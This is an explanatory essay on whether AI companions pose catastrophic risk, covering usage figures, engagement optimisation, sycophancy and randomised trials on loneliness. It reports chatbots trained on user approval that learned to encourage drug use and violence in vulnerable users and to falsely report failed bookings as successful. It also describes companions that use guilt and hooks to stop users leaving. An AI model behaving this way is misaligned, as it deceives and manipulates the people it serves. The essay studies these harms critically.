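# Do AI companions pose a catastrophic or existential risk, and what would make them safe?

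## What is an AI companion, and when would a harm count as catastrophic?

An AI companion is an AI system with which a person has an ongoing relationship resembling friendship, family or romance. Most companions are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to what the user writes. People tell them about their day, ask them for advice, flirt with them, and sometimes call them a best friend. Public concern has centred on individual users, who may become lonelier or more dependent. A larger and much less tested worry is that companions could harm humanity as a whole if enough people use them and developers put enough effort into making people want them.

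Researchers disagree about which AI systems count as companions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on detecting unhealthy attachment in conversations with AI, includes only systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, similarly defines companions as chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", often by adopting intimate social roles. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designers intended and even if the person also uses it for something practical. Companionship between people is mutual, but for companionship with a machine the paper requires only that the support seem mutual to the human. It takes no stance on whether the machine benefits.

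Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on the definition. Dedicated apps such as Replika, where the user befriends or dates a persona, and Character.AI, which offers a large cast of characters to talk to, are companions on any of these definitions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants, but Knox and colleagues point out that people also go to them for social and therapeutic support. Some people form a relationship with an assistant unintentionally during ordinary work. The wide definition is better for a question about large-scale harm, because one person can use a program to find recipes while another confides in the same program every night.

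### How many people have one

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49% use chatbots, 10% ever use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% ever use them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts companionship use at 7% among adults under 30 and 1% among those 65 and older. The share who keep up a regular bond is presumably smaller, since these figures include people who use chatbots this way only rarely.

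Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey Elon University ran in May, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". That is almost seven times Pew's 4%, mostly because of how the survey defined the category. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those are about 5% and 2.4% of adult internet users, much closer to Pew's figure. Small changes in wording affect the result even within the Elon survey, where 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". The sample was also fairly small. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, give a margin of error of 3.68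 points on 1,000 respondents.

General assistants have far more users than dedicated companion apps. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI. Among the companion users in Elon's survey, the shares are 83% and 8%. These figures cover use for any purpose, but even if every Character.AI user in the Elon group used it because they were lonely, most of those who turn to AI when lonely would be using something else. A law that covers only companion apps could therefore miss much of the companionship people get from AI. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in US legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law.

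Teenagers report much higher use. In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion, according to Nightingale in *One third of American teens use AI chatbots for social interaction*. 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day. Only 33% used one for social interaction and relationships, which is fewer than half of those who had tried one.

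The figures for romance are the least reliable. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly talk to a chatbot that simulates a committed romantic partner, and that another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Gallup's figure is just about compatible with Pew's 7% for companionship of every kind among the under-30s, because Pew's margin of error for that age group is 4.3 points. The 15% is too high to fit Pew's figure unless young people with partners differ from the rest, or people who flirt with a chatbot don't think of it as companionship. One of the two institutes behind *Secret Soulmates* has a mission to strengthen marriage, and the report calls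 AI romance "counterfeit". Its figure shouldn't be dismissed for that, but it is some reason to wait for a second survey that finds the same.

Company data give an even lower figure because they count conversations instead of people. The essay *AI friends too cheap to meter* cites research by OpenAI and Anthropic that found only 2% to 3% of conversations involve emotional or companionship talk. This could understate how many people use AI for companionship, since many may do so only occasionally and OpenAI's study excluded minors. No comparable survey covers the whole world, but some companion apps have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

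None of these figures measures dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* separates emotional reliance, the extent to which someone turns to an AI for support and for managing feelings, from overreliance, which becomes intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* converts another OpenAI figure, 0.07% of weekly users, into about 490,000 people, so 0.15% would be roughly a million.

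### What it means to optimise a companion

A chatbot starts as a language model that developers train to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but not yet helpful or pleasant to talk to. Developers next give it example conversations to imitate, and then ask people to compare two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. They use a large number of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how well people would like any given reply. The chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The chatbot therefore becomes warmer if raters tend to prefer warm replies to blunt ones, and more sycophantic if they tend to prefer agreement to correction. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth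 or of their interests.

After release, a company can train its chatbot further on users' thumbs-up clicks. It can also give two versions of the chatbot to two groups of users, compare how many messages each group sends or how many people return the next day, and keep the version with the higher figure. Repeating this month after month pushes the product towards higher engagement, even if nobody retrains the model. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

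An optimising companion is one whose behaviour developers have repeatedly adjusted, through training or selection, to raise some score. The score is usually a proxy objective, meaning something measurable, such as minutes of use, that stands in for something hard to measure, such as whether the user's life is going well. Raising it can therefore cause harm even if nobody intends it and the program doesn't want anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in AI generally, the mathematical objectives used in training often capture "only part of what developers intend".

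It may be harder to measure whether a companion works well than whether other products do. If an agent writes code, developers can test whether the code runs correctly. *AI friends too cheap to meter* argues that because a companion's whole purpose is the relationship, developers can only go by whether the user keeps chatting. That seems too strong, since a developer could ask users a month later whether they had seen their friends, and train on the answers. But those answers take longer and cost more to collect than minutes of use, which developers get free from every session.

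### Catastrophic and existential harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to a large part of humanity, from which recovery is possible. The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which applies the term to anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. Both terms describe how severe a harm would be, not how likely it is, so an existential risk can be very unlikely. If companions halved the world's births for two generations before people went back to raising families, that would be a catastrophe, and it could become an existential one if births never recovered.

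If all of the million or so ChatGPT users who may be unusually attached came to serious harm, some would die, as in the suicides that bereaved families and reporters have already linked to companions. This would be terrible, but it would affect about one living person in 8,000, leave most families and institutions working, and largely stop once the company withdrew the product. In a different scenario, everyone has a companion, prefers it to other people and reports being happy. Over the decades, people give up raising children, arguing about politics and making discoveries together, until nobody is left who wants to start again or knows how. This could count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, which is based on the loss of humanity's lasting potential, even if everyone is content. The lost potential must also have been desirable, which is a value judgement. Someone who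 thinks that happiness is all that matters might deny that anything was lost.

International assessments of AI risk have so far treated companions as a more modest problem. The first interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) gave companions their own short section, alongside its coverage of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the labour market. It listed emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm as suggested risks, noted that companions might also relieve loneliness and depression, and called the risks underexplored.

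The full edition of February 2026 sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Companions fall among the systemic risks, under "risks to human autonomy", where autonomy means the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. A risk is "systemic" in this sense if it comes from the wide deployment of AI across society, however large or small the risk is. The EU's AI Act uses the same word for risks of large-scale harm. Scenarios in which AI systems escape all human control fall under malfunctions.

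The experts consider whether harms to individuals could add up. Losses of autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they crossed a threshold and set off wider effects. People with weakened judgement might also become worse at overseeing AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such combined effects. It is therefore only weakly reassuring that nobody has observed one.

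AI companions might cause catastrophic or existential harm in three main ways. People who are satisfied with an AI partner might have fewer children, or none, until populations shrink too far to recover easily. Companions might replace human love and friendship so thoroughly that something of great value disappears for good, even if nobody misses it. Or a company, a government or an AI system might use hundreds of millions of people's attachment to their companions to influence what they believe, what they buy and how they vote.

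## Why might a companion be trained to hold on to its users?

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that all three bring in more when people stay longer. That gives companies a motive to hold on to users. A chatbot can learn to cling to the person using it without being instructed to, if its developers reward something measurable that clinging happens to increase.

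### How a score produces clinging

Suppose a lonely user opens her AI companion, which can reply in one of two ways. Reply A encourages her to see a friend. She chats for 20 minutes, leaves, and ends up 2 points better off on a welfare scale. Reply B draws her into a talk about how lonely she is. She stays for 60 minutes and ends up 1 point worse off. These numbers are made up to illustrate the problem, and welfare has no agreed unit.

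If training rewards only minutes of use, a reply that leads to 60 minutes scores higher than one that leads to 20, and over many rounds the chatbot learns to respond to loneliness with more conversation. Developers get the same effect when they compare versions of the chatbot and keep the more engaging one.

A developer who cares about users might add their welfare to the score, multiplied by a weight w:

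score = minutes + w × welfare

A now scores 20 + 2w and B scores 60 − w, so A wins only if 3w is greater than 40. That means the developer has to value one point of welfare at more than about 13.3 minutes of use. At a weight of 10, B still wins by 50 to 40. A company can sincerely include welfare in the score and still train a companion that keeps lonely people at home, if it gives welfare too little weight.

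A weight that works at first can also stop working. Suppose the developer sets w at 15, so that A beats B by 50 to 45. Further training then finds Reply C, which hints at a secret and keeps the user talking for 180 minutes but lowers their welfare by 2 points. C scores 150, and A would beat it only if w were above 40. Training is more likely to find a reply like C if it runs longer or the chatbot is more capable.

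The example so far assumes that the developer can measure welfare. In practice, the easiest substitute is to ask the user for a rating at the end of the chat. If B was more comforting at the time, she might give it a 3 and A a 1. A then scores 20 + w and B scores 60 + 3w, so B wins at every positive w, and raising w increases its lead.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training already prevented almost all of the behaviour they were worried about. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings over repeated rounds until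 approval stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation.

The setting closest to companionship was a therapy-like chat. Users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and approved of replies that supported what they already wanted to do. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to give harmful replies, which became more extreme with further training until it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them, so the trained chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

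A chatbot trained to please people who reward bad advice learns to give bad advice, which isn't very surprising. It is more worrying that this happened in the therapy setting even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The chatbot encouraged those users in their harmful habits and gave the other 98% sound advice. The researchers had written hints that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when they left the gullibility out.

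The majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority, because a chatbot can reply differently to different people. In the simplest case, 98% of users approve of sound advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice wins approval from 98%, while giving each group what it prefers wins approval from everyone, so training pushes towards the second pattern. Companions seem especially prone to this. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so training on their choices can only teach tricks that work on raters in general. A companion may have details about its user, such as a divorce or which evenings are the worst, that could help it tailor its replies.

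The researchers tried to prevent the harm in two ways, neither of which worked reliably. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. They then had another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of the trip, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change in the trained models, and detected none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A regulator who tested a companion with generic questions could therefore pass one that was harming its most dependent users.

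The experiment has limits. The researchers decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, so the 2% is an assumption. Nobody knows the real share. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. The chatbot was small even for 2024, although the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. The researchers didn't use real people because that would have been expensive, and hard to justify when the chatbot might encourage them to use drugs. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human approval led language models to mislead real raters about whether their answers were correct.

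### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Five months later, OpenAI accidentally ran something like this experiment on the public. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

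OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the problem of the weight w in a real product. Adding a new signal reduced the influence of the part of the score that protected users, even though nobody removed that part.

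Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the new version. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over personality problems, even when the metrics look good.

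OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help a user who enjoys flattery today and regrets it next month, but it would do less for someone who stays satisfied with a companion that is bad for them.

The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can push a chatbot used by 500 million people a week in a harmful direction. It is weaker evidence that such training makes a chatbot hold on to its users, because OpenAI described a signal based on clicks rather than time spent and didn't report that people stayed longer. OpenAI also made the diagnosis itself, within a week of the rollback, and outsiders can't check it against the training data.

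### What companion apps do at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot one more chance to reply. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in each of three chatbot datasets. The share rose with conversation length, to more than half in some of the longest. A tactic for keeping users from leaving when they say goodbye therefore reaches the most involved users most often.

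The researchers then tested six apps by saying goodbye 200 times on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, such as by making the user feel guilty for going, ignoring the goodbye, or describing physically holding the user back. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish. The reported average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

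A second study tested whether these answers work. The researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. They randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined how Jessie answered. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages |
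|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| A hint that she had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.59 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| A plea that she needed the user | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a fourteenfold increase in engagement. The number of messages rose by roughly that much, but the time spent rose only about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. The extra 82 seconds is a small harm by itself, but a company that measures engagement across millions of conversations would notice the increase.

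Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other answers. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after 8 p.m. These participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. People who have talked to the same companion for a year might find it harder to leave, or they might have learned to ignore such remarks.

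None of this proves that the companies trained their companions to behave this way. The behaviour could also come from the fiction that language models learn from, in which lovers beg each other to stay, or from the characters that users write themselves on some of these apps. But the apps differ so much that design or training choices probably matter. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a public good as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. It is only one app, so we can't tell from the contrast which of these differences was responsible.

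Judging a single message can be harder than these categories suggest. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, describes companions that ended every turn with another question. When one participant left for school, his companion would tell him to enjoy his day and add that she wanted to hear all about it that night. A good friend might say the same. The difference is whether the companion would still have been trained to say it if such remarks made people use the app less, and neither the user nor an outside researcher can tell that from the transcript.

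### Would competition favour better companions?

If a companion harms users by holding on to them, they could switch to one that doesn't. Sotala's *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023) argued that loving a chatbot could be good for many people. Sotala disclosed that he worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots. In the comments, he and a reader called Raemon disagreed about which kind of companion would win in the market.

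Sotala expected competition to favour companions that are good for their users. Raemon had brought up Facebook, which many people keep using even though they think it manipulates them. Sotala replied that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. This is a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. A chatbot is just as useful if nobody else has one, so a user who feels manipulated can leave without losing anyone. He compared companions to computer games, which some companies design to be compulsive but which players can easily leave for something else. He also thought a companion's openness would help people who had become too attached, since they could talk to it about the attachment. He accepted that manipulative bots would hook some people, perhaps about as many as other vices do, and expected the share to shrink.

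Raemon thought companions built for engagement would beat healthier ones. Companies have an economic incentive to build whatever keeps people hooked, and public anger hasn't ended Facebook or the lottery. Competitors who try to build a healthier product usually start with less money and fewer features. The most successful chatbot companies would probably find a way to attach their chatbots to a product that does have network effects. Raemon also expected the people most drawn to companions to already be in a worse psychological state than average, which would make it harder for them to shop around.

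Much of this depends on how long users keep using the app. In the Friday-evening example, Reply B gets three times as many minutes as Reply A. If a companion that behaves like A keeps its users more than three times as long, even a company that cares only about total minutes should prefer it. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for this. Companion apps eventually lose many of their users, and in the researchers' final experiment manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. But that experiment measured what people said they would do, and needy or coercive language did the most damage. In the earlier study, people stayed longest after the hint at one more thing, and only about 4% of those who kept writing after it reacted badly. A company that responded to complaints might therefore remove coercive goodbyes, such as the grabbed arm,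 but keep the hint.

Measuring use over a longer period doesn't always favour the user either. If a companion gradually talks someone out of seeing friends, that person may use it more for years, and a company that measured only long-term use would count this as a success. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as developers get better at training chatbots on long conversations, but when they tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to show this.

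Attachment can also keep people using a companion without network effects, even if none of their friends use it. Someone who leaves a companion after two years gives up its memory of those years and a personality they have grown fond of, and a rival can't easily supply either. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, users protested until the company brought it back.

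Sotala became more pessimistic after reading many enthusiastic reviews of the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. He didn't conclude that Raemon had been right about Facebook, because people who dislike Facebook know they dislike it, whereas a surprisingly large number of people might sincerely believe a sycophantic chatbot is good for them. He now compared such chatbots to communities that maintain false beliefs by rewarding members for agreeing. Social disapproval discourages gambling partly because gamblers tend to share it, but it has much less effect on people who think their critics are wrong.

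This is a serious problem for his original argument. Competition gives people what they choose, so it protects them from a harmful companion only if they can tell that it is harming them. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether companions harm most of their users.

### What companies have done

OpenAI's conduct doesn't fully match either prediction. It withdrew the sycophantic update within days, the kind of quick correction Sotala hoped for. But the users who tested the update had liked it, and OpenAI withdrew it without waiting for them to move to a healthier competitor.

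In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, in a planned "adult mode". *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted a specialist who thought the motive was "quick money", since subscriptions weren't earning much. In January 2026 OpenAI met its own council of advisers on wellbeing, who unanimously objected that the feature could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way in. The company told them it was going ahead anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. OpenAI's staff had identified similar dangers, including compulsive use and the crowding out of offline relationships. At one point the company's system for estimating users' ages was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, and roughly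 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week.

Events went much as Raemon would have predicted until 26 March 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. According to an AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company wanted to do long-term research on erotic conversation and emotional attachment before deciding. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) that employees and investors had raised concerns about the effect on society and that the company wanted to concentrate on its core products. OpenAI cancelled its video generator, Sora, at around the same time.

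A company can therefore give up a feature that would probably have increased engagement. But the pressure to do so came from staff, advisers and investors, and had little to do with customers choosing a better companion. It also helped that OpenAI had other things to sell, since a company with a general assistant can earn money from programmers and offices and treat romance as a distraction. A company that sells only companionship might have to give up its business to show the same restraint.

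Erotic content is also only one way to hold on to users, and dropping it doesn't determine how the chatbot behaves when a lonely user wants to talk all night. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need real-world relationships. If that training works, it is equivalent to putting a high weight on welfare in the score, but the company hasn't said how much engagement it would give up to keep that weight high.

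Meta's record gives more support to Raemon's prediction. *Engineered for Attachment* (Mishra and Warr, 2025) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's companions would talk about sex with users, including children. Those companions were on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, where people's friends already are. This is very close to the bundling Raemon predicted two years earlier.

OpenAI has shelved adult mode but could revive it if its finances or leadership changed. In early September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported, and ChatGPT continued to refuse erotic requests.

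## What do companions do to users and their human relationships?

People usually feel a little less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. But researchers who followed people for a month found no lasting benefit from a friendlier chatbot, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance. This should make the groups alike at the start, so a difference at the end probably comes from whatever the researchers varied.

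### A month with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Participants either typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more expressive one. Within each format, some had personal conversations, for example about what they were most grateful for, some discussed impersonal subjects such as history and technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

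These choices made little difference. After the researchers adjusted for how long people chatted, those who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than those who typed, by 0.04 and 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also a little less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than free ones but less emotionally dependent. The lower dependence is the opposite of what you'd expect if confiding in a chatbot made people need it.

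Across the whole trial, loneliness fell slightly and so did socialising with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether chatbots caused either change, and the researchers mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. ChatGPT was also a fairly benign companion. In text conversations, about 23% of its messages on average reminded users of the value of human connection. An app built to keep people talking might have worse effects.

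Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found which changes to those numbers made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and take an interest in the user, then adjusted the strength of those changes while the model was replying. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics, and 89% finished.

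At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People who used warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased even as they felt less understood. They were also more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and more interested in having an AI companion in future. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

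After four weeks, emotional health didn't differ measurably between users of the warm and cold versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, didn't differ reliably either. People who talked about emotional subjects ended up slightly worse off emotionally than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. These comparisons are all between chatbot users, so they don't show whether those people would have been better or worse off without a chatbot.

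An average can hide a minority who fare badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking for the chatbot fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That share isn't alarming by itself, because there are four combinations of rising and falling, and random changes would put about a quarter of people in each. The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who used a warm version and also talked about personal matters, it was about one more in every 11.

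Users became most attached to moderately warm models, since the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than this, and models have been getting warmer. Companies could therefore increase attachment without making models so warm that users would find it excessive.

### Relief straight after a conversation

Companions look better in shorter experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity. Loneliness fell by about 7 points both for people who talked to an AI companion and for people who talked to a stranger online. It didn't change reliably for people who watched YouTube, and it rose by about 5 points for people who did nothing. Only 54 people talked to the companion and 46 to a stranger, so this is weak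 evidence that the two work equally well. A friend would also be a harder comparison than a stranger.

In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an emotionless assistant running on the same model reduced it by 2.1. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and this explained most of the difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from how the chatbot responds, not just from having something to do.

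The researchers also ran a week-long study in which 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes every day, while a control group of 362 people only reported how lonely they were. Each chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, and the drop recurred throughout the week. But loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, and no faster among people with a companion, so there was no sign that the daily relief built up.

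*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the psychology of attachment to AI, describes a study in which people who texted a randomly assigned peer every day became less lonely than people who texted an AI companion. The comparison may have favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly in person beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Even if texting a person does help more, lonely people rarely have someone assigned to text with them, whereas anyone with a phone can open a companion app.

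### What happens when people stop using AI

People who have never used a chatbot are hard to find, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took chatbots away from people who already used them. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

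Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also met others in person more often and felt better supported, but their general wellbeing didn't improve. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations.

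These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so companionship can't explain much of the result. That share is close to the one in the company data described earlier. Zhao and colleagues make the same point by citing Phang and colleagues' usage study, which accompanied the MIT and OpenAI trial. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Practical requests like these also help people keep in touch.

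If people become lonelier when AI replaces these small exchanges, they might become lonelier still when it replaces long talks with friends. But a companion also offers comfort, which a recipe doesn't, so we can't tell from the trial whether the result for companions would be better or worse.

The result also needs a second trial. Participants knew what they were giving up, so those paid $80 to go two weeks without AI may have expected to become more sociable and reported that they had. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. The researchers adjusted for the missing responses, but they couldn't know how those people felt. They had also planned the trial to detect effects about three times as large as the one they found.

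### Why companion users look lonelier in surveys

Surveys can make a helpful companion look harmful, because lonely people are more likely to want one. De Freitas and colleagues cite a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student. Replika may have made them lonelier, or they may already have been lonely when they downloaded it.

Companion users can be lonelier than non-users even if companions reduce loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to get one. Suppose a town has 200 lonely people, who score 70 on a loneliness scale, and 800 others, who score 30. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others get a companion, which lowers each user's score by 5 points. The 180 users now average about 47 and the 820 non-users about 35, so a survey would find that users are about 12 points lonelier.

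Researchers can partly solve this by following the same people over time and comparing them with their own earlier scores. But someone whose partner leaves in March may be both lonelier and using a companion more by June because of the breakup. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Zhao's, reports that sustained companionship predicts less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This finding is more believable because it agrees with the deactivation trial, but a breakup could produce the same pattern.

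Selection can make companions look better too. People who dislike a companion tend to delete it, so a survey of long-term users mostly reaches people who think it is good for them.

### Does more use do more harm?

The most worrying result Fang and colleagues report from the MIT and OpenAI trial is that people who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and used it more compulsively, even after adjusting for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but one averaged almost 28.

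But participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, so this part of the trial has the same weakness as a survey. A person who was becoming lonelier for some other reason might have chatted for longer.

Other studies don't show a simple relationship between minutes of use and harm. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had used AI for more minutes a day benefited no more from giving it up than people who had used it less. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. The researchers suggest this may be because AI had gradually become part of their routines, but early users may also differ from later ones in other ways. In De Freitas's week-long study, people who sent more messages felt slightly more relief.

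Kirk and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot for a month with people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed personal matters every weekday had about the same emotional health as those who talked once. But people were about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single conversation. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups either, because the researchers recruited the groups for separate studies.

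None of these researchers randomly assigned some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour. Zhao's trial compared two weeks without AI with one day without it. We can learn about the effects of stopping from that comparison, but very little about what daily limit would be safe, so anyone who proposes one has to guess the number.

### Harm that builds up slowly

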